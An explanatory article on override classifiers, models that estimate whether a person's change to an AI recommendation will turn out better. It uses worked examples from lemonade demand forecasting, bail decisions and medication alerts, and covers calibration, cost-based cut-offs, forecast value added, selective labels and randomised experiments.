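# Predicting when a human override of an AI system is correct

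## Overrides and the model that judges them

In many workplaces, an AI system recommends a decision and a person can change it. For example, a supermarket planner might raise a sales forecast, or a judge might release a defendant whose risk score points to detention. Such a change is usually called an *override*. An override can turn out better or worse than the recommendation, and nobody knows which when the person makes it.

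An *override classifier* is a second model, built from records of earlier overrides, that estimates the probability that a given override is better than the recommendation it replaces. The name is not standard, and most of the direct work comes from demand forecasting, where researchers use the terms "improvement probabilities" and "value-added" overrides. In other fields, even basic evidence on overrides is scarce. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, found that judges often override risk scores and that there is little evidence on when this improves their decisions.

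### One forecast from start to finish

Suppose a supermarket chain uses an AI system to forecast how many bottles of lemonade each store will sell in the coming week. The system uses past sales, prices, discounts, the season and the weather, and it forecasts 100 bottles for one store. This system is the *base model*, whose recommendation a person may accept or replace.

The forecast goes to a planner, the *operator*. She has heard that there will be a street festival outside the store on Saturday, so she raises the forecast from 100 to 130. The festival is *private information*, meaning something the operator knows about the case that is not in the chain's recorded data.

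Before placing the order, the chain runs the override classifier on the planner's change. Like the base model, the classifier has no information about the festival. Its inputs describe the override and its context: the planner raised the forecast by 30%, and the base model's recent forecasts for this product have been off by about 12 bottles a week. A little over six in ten similar past overrides helped, and the classifier outputs a 62% chance that this one will. The chain can now order for 130, go back to 100, or ask the planner for her reasons.

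The store sells 125 bottles that week. The base model's forecast missed by 25 and the planner's by 5, so this was a *correct override*, one that led to a better result than the recommendation would have. If the store had sold 110, the override would have been incorrect even though the planner was right that sales would exceed the base model's forecast, because her forecast would have missed by 20 and the base model's by only 10. If only the size of the miss matters, the override is correct when sales exceed 115 bottles, halfway between the two forecasts, so the classifier's 62% means a 62% chance of selling more than 115.

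### Classifiers, features, labels and calibrated probabilities

A *classifier* is a program that sorts cases into categories, here overrides that help and overrides that do not. Most classifiers first produce a probability, which users turn into a category by choosing a cut-off.

A *feature* is a recorded property of the case that the classifier takes as input. Examples are the direction of the planner's change and the base model's recent accuracy on the product. The raw size of the change is a poor feature, because thirty extra bottles is a small change if weekly sales normally swing by 40 and a large one if they swing by 5. Dividing the change by the normal swing is better. Baker introduced this ratio in a 2018 MIT thesis on classifying forecast overrides.

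A *label* is the answer the classifier should have given for a past case. The chain can work it out once the week is over. In the invented records below, the label is 1 if the planner's forecast came closer to actual sales than the base model's, and 0 otherwise.

| Base model's forecast | Planner's forecast | Units sold | Base model's error | Planner's error | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 120 | 84 | 4 | 36 | 0 |
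| 200 | 150 | 160 | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| 60 | 75 | 66 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| 100 | 130 | 125 | 25 | 5 | 1 |

To train the classifier, its builders add the features to thousands of such rows and use software to adjust the classifier's internal settings until its probabilities fit the labels well. They then test it on overrides held back from training, because a model can fit old cases perfectly by memorising them and still fail on new ones.

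The classifier's output is useful as a probability only if it is *calibrated*, which means that stated probabilities match frequencies. Of the overrides that the classifier scores at 62%, about 62 in 100 should turn out correct. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the example of released convicts with a predicted 10% chance of reoffending, of whom close to 10% should reoffend. They add that very few validation studies of risk scores report calibration.

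A good classifier has to be calibrated and also give high scores to overrides that help and low scores to those that do harm. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) examined planners' changes to AI forecasts at a large European grocer. About half of the changes helped, according to their university's summary, KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*. A classifier that returned 50% for every override at that grocer would be almost perfectly calibrated but useless, because it would not distinguish the helpful overrides from the harmful ones.

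The 62% describes past overrides with the same recorded features as this one. The planner, who knows about the festival, may have good reason to be more confident, and another planner who made the same change on a hunch would get the same score.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Several kinds of model use records of human decisions, and their outputs can look alike even when they predict different things. Imdahl (2023), in the lecture slides *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making*, presents two of the questions such models address: will the human switch, and will the human improve the recommendation?

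A model that predicts whether an operator will override an AI system does not predict whether the override will be correct. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, studied packing workers in Alibaba's warehouses, who departed from the algorithm's packing instructions for 5.8% of packages. Most of these workers chose a larger box. The purpose of predicting these departures was to change the instructions in advance. But the departures also made packing slower, so a high probability of an override did not mean that the override was a good one. If a firm trained a model on whether planners change forecasts, and then used its scores to judge their changes, it would be rewarding planners for doing what planners usually do.

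A *deferral* rule decides, before the person has answered, whether a case should go to the AI or to the person. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) argues that automating a task includes choosing which cases to give to the algorithm, and that this choice depends on estimating the algorithm's and the human's likely error on each case. CoDoC, a system from Google researchers, applies this principle to medical images by either relying on an AI's reading or passing the case to a clinician.

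An override classifier predicts whether an override that someone has already proposed is correct. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee (2025) built the experiments in *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting* around this question. An AI produces a demand forecast, a planner accepts or revises it, and a supervisor picks the final figure after seeing an estimated probability that the revision improves the forecast.

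Judging an override differs from deferral mostly in timing, which changes the available evidence. A deferral rule runs before the planner has entered the 130. It can draw on the product's history and on how planners have done with similar products. An override classifier can also use the fact that this planner chose to change this forecast by 30% this week. Planners at the grocer changed only about 5% of forecasts, so a change is itself a signal, though possibly a weak one, that the planner noticed something. According to KLU's summary, large increases were common there and often inaccurate, while decreases were rarer and more accurate. A deferral rule cannot use that difference directly, because the planner has not yet raised or lowered the forecast.

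The grocer's figures also show how far apart the answers can be. Of every 1,000 forecasts, planners changed about 50, and about 25 of those changes helped. The average chance that a planner will override is therefore 5%. The chance that a planner will both override and improve the forecast is 2.5%, and the chance that an override, once made, is correct is 50%:

P(override and correct) = P(override) × P(correct, given an override) = 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025

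Estimates like the 2.5% figure can help decide which decisions to automate. Imdahl, Schmidt and Hoberg (2025), in *Targeted Automation and Sustaining Human-AI Learning*, predicted whether planners at an equipment manufacturer would improve each recommended purchase order, and automated the orders where this looked unlikely. This is close to deferral, although the probabilities come from records of overrides. Someone who mistook a 2.5% score from such a model for the probability that an actual override was correct would reject nearly all overrides, including the half that were good.

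An override classifier also, by definition, gives no estimate for the recommendations that operators leave alone, including some they should have changed.

### The broken leg

The dispute over whether a person or a formula should have the last word is much older than machine learning. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, framed it in 1954 in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts of a case in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines them. The formulas could be very crude. In a 1928 parole study, the sociologist Ernest Burgess did little more than count the favourable and unfavourable facts in each prisoner's file. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, recall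 that the book drew on about 20 comparisons and that the formula did at least as well as the expert in every one. Of the 136 studies in their own count, 64 favoured the formula, 64 found the two about equal, and 8 favoured the expert.

Meehl himself supplied the best-known case for an override. Suppose an equation gives a probability of 0.90 that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would override the prediction. The equation is still sound, but it leaves out broken legs because they are so rare among cinema-goers.

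The broken-leg example is persuasive because anyone can verify the fracture, its effect on the evening is close to certain, and the equation plainly did not include it. The planner's festival is also a real event, but she has to guess how much lemonade it will sell. Operators also sometimes act on a "broken leg" that the formula already includes. KLU's summary describes planners who overcompensated for the weather or for a discount when the AI had already allowed for both. They do better when they know something the system lacks, such as a local event or a competitor's move. In certain cases of this sort, the odds of a better forecast rise above 70%, according to Kai Hoberg, one of the researchers.

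Meehl's side of the argument generally opposed overrides. In *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) reported that experts who saw a formula's output and could adjust it did worse than the formula alone. They conceded that researchers had tested this in only a few settings. They also listed medical exceptions in which doctors who had examined the patients in person beat the formula, and these doctors may have noticed things that the formula didn't include. They advised adding whatever experts notice to the formula.

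That advice is good when the same kind of fact recurs and someone can record it. A supermarket chain, for example, could buy a calendar of street festivals. The advice helps little with facts that occur only once or that nobody thought to record, and these are the cases where an override classifier can be of some use. Only the operator knows the fact, and the classifier estimates how much weight the operator's action deserves.

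### From averages to single overrides

In business forecasting, firms can measure whether overrides improve accuracy. Most organisations produce a sales forecast automatically and then adjust it by hand, according to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024). Both versions can later be checked against actual sales, and the difference between their errors is called *forecast value added*. The same paper describes the effects of these adjustments as highly variable, often with only a small net improvement after many hours of work. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) lists bias, overreaction and undocumented changes among the known faults of manual adjustment.

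Overrides can have an average effect near zero even when individual overrides matter. If half of them help and half do a similar amount of harm, a firm gets about the same result from accepting them all as from banning them all, but it could do much better by accepting only the helpful ones. There is some evidence that people are more likely to override a machine when it is wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff who screen calls to a child-abuse hotline with the help of a risk score. The screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score misestimated the risk, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval.

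### Two ways to be wrong

Anyone who acts on an override classifier's score can mistakenly discard a correct override or accept a wrong one. In the lemonade case, discarding the planner's correct change leaves the store with 100 bottles when customers want 125. If rain cancels the festival and the store sells 90, accepting her change leaves it with 40 extra bottles instead of the 10 that the base model's forecast would have left.

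No cut-off removes both. Raising it makes the chain discard more correct overrides, and lowering it makes the chain accept more wrong ones. With calibrated scores, the best cut-off depends on what each mistake costs. Let D be the average cost of discarding a correct override, A the average cost of accepting a wrong one, and p the classifier's probability that the override is correct. Accepting is the better bet when p × D is greater than (1 − p) × A, which is the same as

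p > A / (A + D)

If turning customers away costs the chain three times as much as storing unsold lemonade, the cut-off is 1/4, and the chain should accept an override with a score of 62%. Unsold fresh sandwiches go in the bin at closing time, so a surplus might cost three times as much as turning customers away. The cut-off would then be 3/4, and the chain should reject an override with the same score.

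Mistakes in a shop cost money, and an accountant can estimate how much, but mistakes on a child-abuse hotline or in a bail court harm people, and different mistakes harm different people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of a cut-off for risk scores a normative matter rather than an empirical one.

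## What counts as a correct override

The cut-off rule works only if someone has already settled which past overrides were correct, and that takes a definition. Let *a* be the action that the AI recommended, *h* the action that the operator chose instead, and *U* the value of an action's result, in whatever unit the organisation cares about. An override is correct when

U(h) > U(a)

The override's *gain* is U(h) − U(a). An override with zero gain is a tie and does not count as correct. Only one of the two actions takes place, so in many fields other than demand forecasting, nobody observes the value of the other.

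The hard part is choosing U, because whether an override is correct can depend on that choice, even in the lemonade example.

### Yes or no, several options, quantities

Suppose X-ray software reports no fracture, the doctor overrides it and reports one, and a later scan shows which is right. Because there are only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right, so predicting that the override is correct is the same as predicting that the AI is wrong. Missing a fracture may be far worse than a false alarm, but that changes only how much the override helps or harms, not whether it helps, as long as the right answer is better than the wrong one.

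With three or more options, the AI and the human can disagree and both be wrong. For example, the AI might suggest pneumonia and the doctor might change this to bronchitis when the patient has a blood clot in the lung. Suppose that in such disagreements the AI is right 50% of the time, the doctor 30%, and neither 20%. The AI is then wrong in half of the cases, but only 30% of the overrides replace a wrong answer with the right one. Using the AI's error rate as the chance of a correct override would overstate that chance by 20 percentage points.

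The remaining 20% need a separate rule. If two wrong diagnoses lead to the same harm, the override is a tie. Sometimes one wrong answer is clearly better than the other. For example, on a five-level urgency scale where 1 is the most urgent, a patient may belong at level 2 when the software assigns level 5 and the nurse assigns level 3. Both are wrong, but the patient is seen sooner under the nurse's rating.

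When the answer is a quantity, hardly anyone is exactly right, and correctness comes in degrees. In the lemonade example, the dividing line of 115 bottles follows from counting only the size of each miss. If customers want y bottles, the override is correct when

|y − 130| < |y − 100|

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives y > (100 + 130) / 2 = 115, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

| Bottles wanted | Base model's miss | Planner's miss | Gain | Correct? |
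|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 12 | 18 | −6 | No |
| 115 | 15 | 15 | 0 | Tie |
| 120 | 20 | 10 | +10 | Yes |

If sales were 112, the planner raised the forecast too far. Had she raised it from 100 to only 120, her override would have been correct, because 112 is above the midpoint of 110. A larger increase raises the midpoint, so sales must be higher for the override to be correct.

The midpoint rule also treats a missing bottle and a surplus bottle as equally bad. Suppose again that a missing bottle costs three times as much as a surplus one, say 3 against 1, and that the chain orders exactly what the forecast says. For demand between 100 and 130, the planner's order is cheaper when

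130 − y < 3(y − 100), which gives y > 107.5

At a demand of 112, the base model's order now costs 36 and the planner's costs 18, so the less accurate forecast saved money. The costs are swapped for the fresh sandwiches, which raises the demand above which the planner's order is the less expensive one to 122.5. At a demand of 120, her forecast is closer than the base model's, but her order costs 30 and the base model's costs 20.

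### Forecast value added and the minimum gain

Businesses usually choose accuracy as their U, and their standard measure of the gain is forecast value added. Gilliland (2013), in *FVA*, defines it as the change in a performance metric that a firm can attribute to one step or participant in its forecasting. The most common metric is the mean absolute percentage error, which is the average of the forecast misses, each taken as a percentage of actual sales. In his example, this error is 50% for a naive forecast that repeats the last period's sales, 40% for the statistical model, and 42% for the final forecast, after managers have changed it. The model therefore added 10 percentage points of value, and the managers' changes removed 2.

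The calculation for a single override is the same, but without the averaging. If 120 bottles sell, the base model's forecast is off by 16.7% and the planner's by 8.3%, so her override reduces the error by 8.3 percentage points. If 112 sell, it increases the error by 5.4 points.

Baker turned forecast value added into a yes/no label, which is 1 if the gain exceeds a threshold that the user sets and 0 otherwise. With the threshold at zero, the label matches the definition above. With the threshold at 10 points, the planner's override at sales of 120 gets a label of 0, even though her forecast was better.

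Planners' time costs money, which is a good reason to require a minimum gain before counting an override as correct. In Baker's case study of 703 overrides, the smallest quarter did little to improve accuracy. But with a threshold, the negative label covers overrides that helped a little as well as those that were harmful or pointless. A low score can therefore help planners see which changes are not worth their effort. It is a bad basis for choosing between the AI's forecast and a finished override, because the planner has already spent the time and going back to the AI's figure would discard small improvements.

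Gains also vary from product to product. Gilliland describes an analysis at Newell Rubbermaid, a maker of household goods, which found that overrides made forecasts 2% worse on average. The analysts there began plotting the distribution of gains across products. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of products.

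### Accuracy and money

A more accurate forecast earns a firm money only if it leads to a better decision. In *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added*, Doherty (2024) objects that the measure ignores this, so a department could improve the forecast and still cost the company money. Doherty is head of communication at Lokad, a software vendor that wants firms to automate these decisions and stands to gain if they stop paying people to adjust forecasts.

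Cases that support him are easy to construct, though. Lokad's *Show me the money* (2024) gives an example in which the automated forecast is 50 units and the staff raise it to 55, which turns out to be closer. The supplier ships in boxes of 50, so the firm may well order one box either way, and it has still paid for the staff's time. Products that rarely sell are another such case. If a shop sells one unit of a spare part every fifth week, a forecast of zero is exactly right in four weeks out of five, but a shop that ordered accordingly would never have the part.

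Baker, who runs a supply-chain consultancy, defended the measure in a debate that Lokad hosted. He cited a trade body's survey of eight consumer-goods companies, in which a 1% reduction in forecast error saved about $1.7 million per billion dollars of revenue on costs such as discounts and excess stock, and about $1 million more on costs such as lost sales. The survey is weak evidence because it covered only eight companies. His stronger argument is that nobody can calculate the return on one forecasting decision in isolation, because purchasing, manufacturing and transport also affect the result.

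A simulation on the trade site Demand Planning offers some support for both sides. It used competing forecasts for Walmart products from a public competition, added realistic costs, pack sizes and ordering rules, and calculated the resulting orders. Across about 9.4 million cases, the more accurate forecast made no difference to the order in 80%, improved the financial result in 12.6% and worsened it in 7.3%. The gains came to $8,376 and the losses to $3,251, so greater accuracy improved the financial result overall.

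Academic studies of the same competition data found similar results. Theodorou and Spiliotis (2023) found in *Better Forecasts or More Appropriate Stock Control Policies?* that better accuracy generally lowered inventory costs, but that a better stock policy could lower them further. Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025) write in *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance* that the relationship between the two may often be weak. The proportions in the simulation may not apply to human overrides, because it compared forecasts from two algorithms. A planner's 30% increase is more likely to change an order than a small difference between two good algorithms.

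So accuracy is a reasonable U for judging a year of overrides but a rough one for a single override. A chain that knows its pack sizes and costs can do better by running both forecasts through its ordering rule and labeling the override by which order would have cost less. Baker's point about isolation still applies, because this label reflects only the costs that the chain can trace to the order.

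### Good decisions with bad results

Under the definition, whether an override is correct depends on its outcome, so even a careless override can be correct. Suppose a doctor in a hurry dismisses an allergy warning without opening the patient's record and prescribes penicillin. The allergy entry was a clerical error, and the penicillin cures the infection faster than the substitute would have, so the override is correct. A second doctor gets the same warning about another patient. She reads the record, finds that he has taken penicillin twice since the entry without trouble, confirms this with him, and prescribes it. He has a severe reaction, so her override is incorrect, even though she made the better decision given what she could know.

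To judge the decision rather than the result, one has to use only what the operator could have known at the time. Call that information I. The override was *sound* if

E[U(h) | I] > E[U(a) | I]

where E is the average over the ways things could have turned out, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the lemonade planner knows there is an 80% chance that the street festival goes ahead, in which case the store will sell 125 bottles, and a 20% chance that rain cancels it, in which case it will sell 90. Raising the forecast to 130 reduces the miss by 20 bottles in the first case and increases it by 30 in the second. Her expected gain is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 30 = 10 bottles. She ought to make the change, and one time in five it will go down as incorrect. Over many such overrides this does little damage, because most of her labels will still be 1.

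The hurried doctor's labels are more misleading. Suppose that 98 of every 100 patients with such an entry tolerate penicillin and gain 1 unit of health from the better drug, while the other two lose 100 units each. The average gain per patient is 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02. A perfectly calibrated classifier would give each of his overrides a 98% chance of being correct, yet his habit would do more harm than good. With A = 100 and D = 1, the cut-off is 100/101, or about 99%, so the override falls just short. Where rare mistakes do great harm, it is safer to estimate the size of the gain as well as its sign.

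Doherty also objects that forecast value added cannot confirm that demand rose for the reason the planner had in mind, so it records only "lucky/unlucky tweaks". This is a fair objection to judging a single override, but it is much less convincing for a long record. A planner whose changes were no better than coin tosses would get at least 8 out of 10 right about one time in 18, but would practically never get 80 out of 100. This is why Vandeput (2021), in *Data Science for Supply Chain Forecasting*, advises firms to measure over several forecasting cycles. Even then, a hundred changes from one hot week are weaker evidence than a hundred spread over a year, because the same weather affects whether many of them turn out right.

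Doherty is right that a good record does not prove good reasons. If the base model's forecasts are 20% too low, any planner who raises them modestly will look excellent, whatever her reasons. An override classifier can still use her record until someone corrects the model and her advantage disappears.

### When the operator wants something else

The operator and the organisation often want different things, although all of this assumes they want the same thing. Baker attributes many upward changes to pressure to hit financial goals, and in his case study the larger upward changes made forecasts less accurate. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) also found that upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones. Upward adjustments were also more often in the wrong direction, which suggested to the researchers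 a general bias towards optimism.

The numbers alone can't distinguish an override made out of optimism from one made out of obedience. Suppose the sales director has promised head office 130 bottles per store, the planner raises the forecast from 100 to 130 to match, and the store sells 104. Her 130 was wrong as a forecast, so a label of 0 is accurate. But she may never have believed it, so the label is poor evidence of how well she forecasts when nobody pressures her. Firms can avoid most of this confusion by recording the target and the forecast in separate fields.

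Fairness is harder to deal with. Suppose a lender's AI recommends refusing an applicant because the risk of default is slightly too high. The loan officer approves the loan because the lender has promised to serve a district that it used to exclude, and the applicant defaults. The override was incorrect if U measures only money, but it may have been correct if U includes the lender's promise. Fairness also usually depends on many decisions together. One loan can't determine whether two groups have equal approval rates, so the gain from a single override may have no definite value. The lender could set a value by deciding how much expected loss it will accept per loan to keep its promise, or it could leave fairness out of the label and check it separately across all overrides. These suggestions follow from the definition, not from a field study. Both require the organisation to choose U before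 it labels any overrides, because otherwise some operators will be judged by a goal they never had.

### Medication alerts

Researchers judge overrides differently in hospitals. When a doctor enters a prescription, software checks it against the patient's allergies, other drugs, age and kidney function, and displays a warning if it finds a problem. Most of these systems apply fixed rules rather than a learned model, but the doctor is still in the operator's position because she can change the prescription or override the alert. Serious harm is rare and can have many causes, so researchers mostly ask clinicians to decide from the patient's record whether the override was *appropriate*, rather than waiting for harm to occur. This is closer to asking whether the override was sound than whether it was correct.

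Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of this kind. Doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The results varied widely even for a single type of alert:

| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63.4–100% |
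| Interaction between drugs | 0–95% |
| Dose | 43.9–88.8% |
| Older patients | 14.3–57% |
| Kidney function | 27–87.5% |

These ranges are approximate at best, since the review's list of studies includes 12% for kidney alerts, well below the stated minimum. Only five of the 23 studies checked whether patients were harmed. In all five, the review reports more adverse drug events from inappropriate overrides, which is some evidence that the reviewers' judgements correspond to actual patient outcomes.

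The 29.4% comes from *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014), a study of alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys. At clinics affiliated with two Boston teaching hospitals, prescribers overrode 78.2% of 4,120 alerts in three years. Reviewers examined 289 of these overrides and judged 85 appropriate. The sample leaned heavily towards prescribers who overrode most often, so 29.4% is not the average doctor's rate.

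The reviewers first looked at six months of kidney values to see whether the decline was steady, then searched the record for evidence supporting the prescriber's stated reason, and finally checked whether the patient had already tried a substitute. Most of the overrides they judged appropriate involved a temporary dip or a borderline value. The alert threshold for the diabetes drug metformin, for example, was a kidney clearance of 50 millilitres a minute. If a patient's clearance is 48 today and was 58 in the preceding months, a reviewer who considers the trend may call the override appropriate, while one who applies the threshold to today's value alone would call it inappropriate.

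Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, got a very different result in a Seoul emergency department, where reviewers judged 340 of 355 overrides (about 96%) justified. But the study chose alerts that doctors often overrode, excluded drug-interaction alerts and others that were hard to assess, and asked whether each alert was relevant to the patient. Only 7.3% of the alerts were relevant, and it is easy to justify overriding an irrelevant alert. The gap between 29% and 96% is therefore weak evidence that doctors in Seoul have better judgement than doctors in Boston.

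Agreement among reviewers does not show that their criteria are right, because people who apply the same detailed rules tend to agree whether or not the rules are good. Researchers measure agreement with *kappa*, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Cho and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.93, after refining their criteria on a trial sample until the reviewers agreed on over 90% of it. In Seoul, kappa for the doctors' responses was only 0.28, so the label there depended a good deal on who reviewed them.

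Reviewers can also give credit only for what is in the record. The Boston prescribers who selected "other" as their reason typed no explanation, and reviewers found just 7 of those 47 overrides appropriate. Some prescribers may have been careless, but others may have learned something from the patient that they didn't write down. A classifier trained on such labels would predict whether a reviewer could find a justification in the chart, so it would tend to give low scores to overrides based on unrecorded information.

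## Finding out who was right when only one decision was carried out

Hospitals ask reviewers to judge overrides partly because nobody can see what would have happened to the same patient under the other decision. This is called the *counterfactual outcome*. A supermarket chain can usually work it out from its sales, because the forecast doesn't affect how many bottles of lemonade customers want.

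This method doesn't work when the product sells out. Suppose the chain rejects the planner's 130, orders 100 bottles and sells out on Friday. Customers may have wanted 104 bottles or 140, and the planner's override would have been correct only if they wanted more than 115. In some trades, lost sales go unrecorded. For example, customers of car-parts shops go elsewhere rather than wait for a back order, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*.

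If the chain leaves sold-out weeks out of its records, the remaining labels are biased in a predictable direction. After rejecting an increase from 100 to 130, it learns the exact demand only when demand is below 100, which means the override was wrong, so every rejected increase that gets a label gets a 0. After accepting a cut from 100 to 70, it learns the exact demand only when demand is below 70, which means the cut was right, so every accepted cut that gets a label gets a 1. Treating sales as demand is no better. If a store orders 70 bottles and sells all 70, the planner's forecast looks perfect even if customers wanted 110. The chain can avoid some of these errors by recording when each shelf ran empty and estimating the lost sales from the hours before.

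### Selective labels

In many other fields, the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. If a judge detains a defendant, the court never learns whether he would have returned for trial or been arrested again had he been released. Researchers call outcomes that are observed only for some decisions *selective labels*, a term that *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) credits to Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017). *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) explains that child-abuse hotlines have the same problem, because whether a child ends up in foster care is known only for the calls that staff chose to investigate.

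Suppose a court has records of 200 overrides of an AI's bail recommendations. For simplicity, assume the court's only aim is to release people who will stay out of trouble and detain those who won't.

| AI's recommendation | Judge's decision | Overrides | Went well | Went badly | No outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detain | Release | 120 | 84 | 36 | 0 |
| Release | Detain | 80 | – | – | 80 |

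The 84 releases that went well were correct overrides. Each of the 80 detentions was correct only if the defendant would have caused trouble if released, which nobody knows. If none of them would have, the share of correct overrides is 84/200, or 42%. If all of them would have, it is (84 + 80)/200, or 82%. The true share could be anywhere in this range. The range spans 40 percentage points because 40% of the overrides were detentions, so collecting 20,000 overrides in the same proportions would not narrow it.

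The court knows that 84 of the 120 releases, or 70%, were correct, but this figure leaves out the 80 detentions. It could estimate how many of those were correct from the outcomes of similar people who were released. If 15% of released defendants with the same recorded features got into trouble, then about 12 of the detentions were correct, and the overall share is 48%. But the judges presumably had some reason for detaining these 80 people and not the others. If they had noticed real signs of danger, perhaps 40% of the 80 would have got into trouble, which makes the overall share 58%. The records are consistent with both estimates. Some researchers still assume that detained people would have had the same outcomes as similar people who were released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a study of sentencing in Virginia that gave jailed people the reoffending rate of released people with the same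 risk score.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions under which the data give a single answer. Among people with the same recorded features, whether the outcome is visible must be unrelated to what it is. Every kind of person must also have some chance of a decision that makes the outcome visible. Private information violates the first condition, and then the data usually give only a range. This is a problem for studying overrides, because private information is the best reason to make one.

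### Letting chance decide which overrides take effect

The most reliable way to fill the gap is an experiment. An organisation records every override, carries out a random half of them, and follows the AI's recommendation in the other half. The two halves then differ only by luck, so

average gain = average result of overrides carried out − average result of overrides ignored

The experiment requires no assumptions about why the operators disagreed with the AI or what they knew. But the operators must behave as they did before the experiment, and decisions in one half must not affect results in the other. The second assumption can fail in a shop, where taking one product off the shelf may increase sales of the product next to it.

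Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, report an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's algorithm flagged underperforming products for removal from each store. The buyers overrode more than half of these recommendations. For 12 months, and for more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed the overrides in some stores and ignored them in randomly selected others. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

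Overrides increased profits on products in the growth stage, which were new to the market, by more than 23%, according to George Mason University. They reduced profits on mature and declining products, the vast majority of the range. The researchers' explanation is that a new part has no sales history for the algorithm to learn from, but buyers can ask the manufacturer. Dealers do the repairs during a car's warranty period and order parts directly from manufacturers, so manufacturers find out early which parts are selling. The researchers learned in interviews that buyers and suppliers talk about this all the time. The experiment did not test whether those conversations produced the gain, but the explanation fits the pattern well. The retailer could also use the result without a classifier, by accepting overrides on new products and rejecting the rest.

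The experiment measured the average effect of many overrides, not whether any single one was correct. An average loss could come from many small mistakes or from a few expensive ones. Stock in this trade turns over only about once a year, so any difference between the two groups of stores on a single part would be mostly due to chance.

In the bail example, however, an experiment would produce individual labels, because releasing a defendant shows how he behaves. Suppose the court released 20 of the 80 detained defendants, chosen at random, and 6 of them got into trouble. At that 30% rate, about 24 of the 80 would get into trouble, so the share of correct overrides would be about (84 + 24)/200, or 54%. With only 20 cases, the share could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 46% to 62%, but that range is less than half as wide as the original one.

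Few courts would release people by lottery against a judge's decision. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) instead proposes randomising whether the human sees the AI's recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge received risk scores and a recommendation only if the case number was even. In the first 1,891 cases, the recommendation made little difference to the judge's decisions or the defendants' behaviour. This design can show whether AI advice helps a judge, but it is much less informative about overrides, because the judge's decision still stands in every case and the data give only bounds on how well the AI would have done alone.

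### Comparing judges who see similar defendants

Courts sometimes come close to running a random experiment. When judges work rotating shifts, which judge a defendant gets is mostly luck, so the defendants whom lenient judges release show how similar defendants whom strict judges detain would have behaved. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) used this near-random assignment to study overrides in a large mid-Atlantic US city.

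The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm added up points for facts such as age, criminal record and current charges. It recommended detention for defendants with the highest risk score for new crimes, about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release. The law allowed judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, so there is less doubt than usual about which *U* to use.

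A simple comparison of misconduct rates would be unfair, because a strict judge who releases only the safest defendants may see less misconduct than a lenient one who is just as good at judging risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of her defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores:

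Δ = M(judge) − M(algorithm at the same release rate)

where M is the share of released defendants who miss court or get arrested again. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, and overrides it only because she wants to release more or fewer people, has a Δ of zero. A positive Δ means that her disagreements with the ranking made things worse.

M(judge) comes straight from the records. M(algorithm) does not, because the judge detained some of the people whom the algorithm would have released. The researchers estimated it in four steps:

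1. Take all defendants with risk scores at or below some cut-off.
2. For each judge, calculate what share of this group she released, and what share of those she released got into trouble.
3. Plot the 62 judges as points, draw a straight line through them, and extend it to a release rate of 100%.
4. Repeat for other cut-offs, to cover the range of the judges' release rates.

Suppose 12% of released defendants get into trouble under judges who release 80%, and 13% do under judges who release 90%. Extending a straight line through these two points to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 14% for all defendants, including those a strict judge would detain. This works only because every judge sees a similar mix of defendants. In the real data, the estimate was 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the algorithm recommended releasing.

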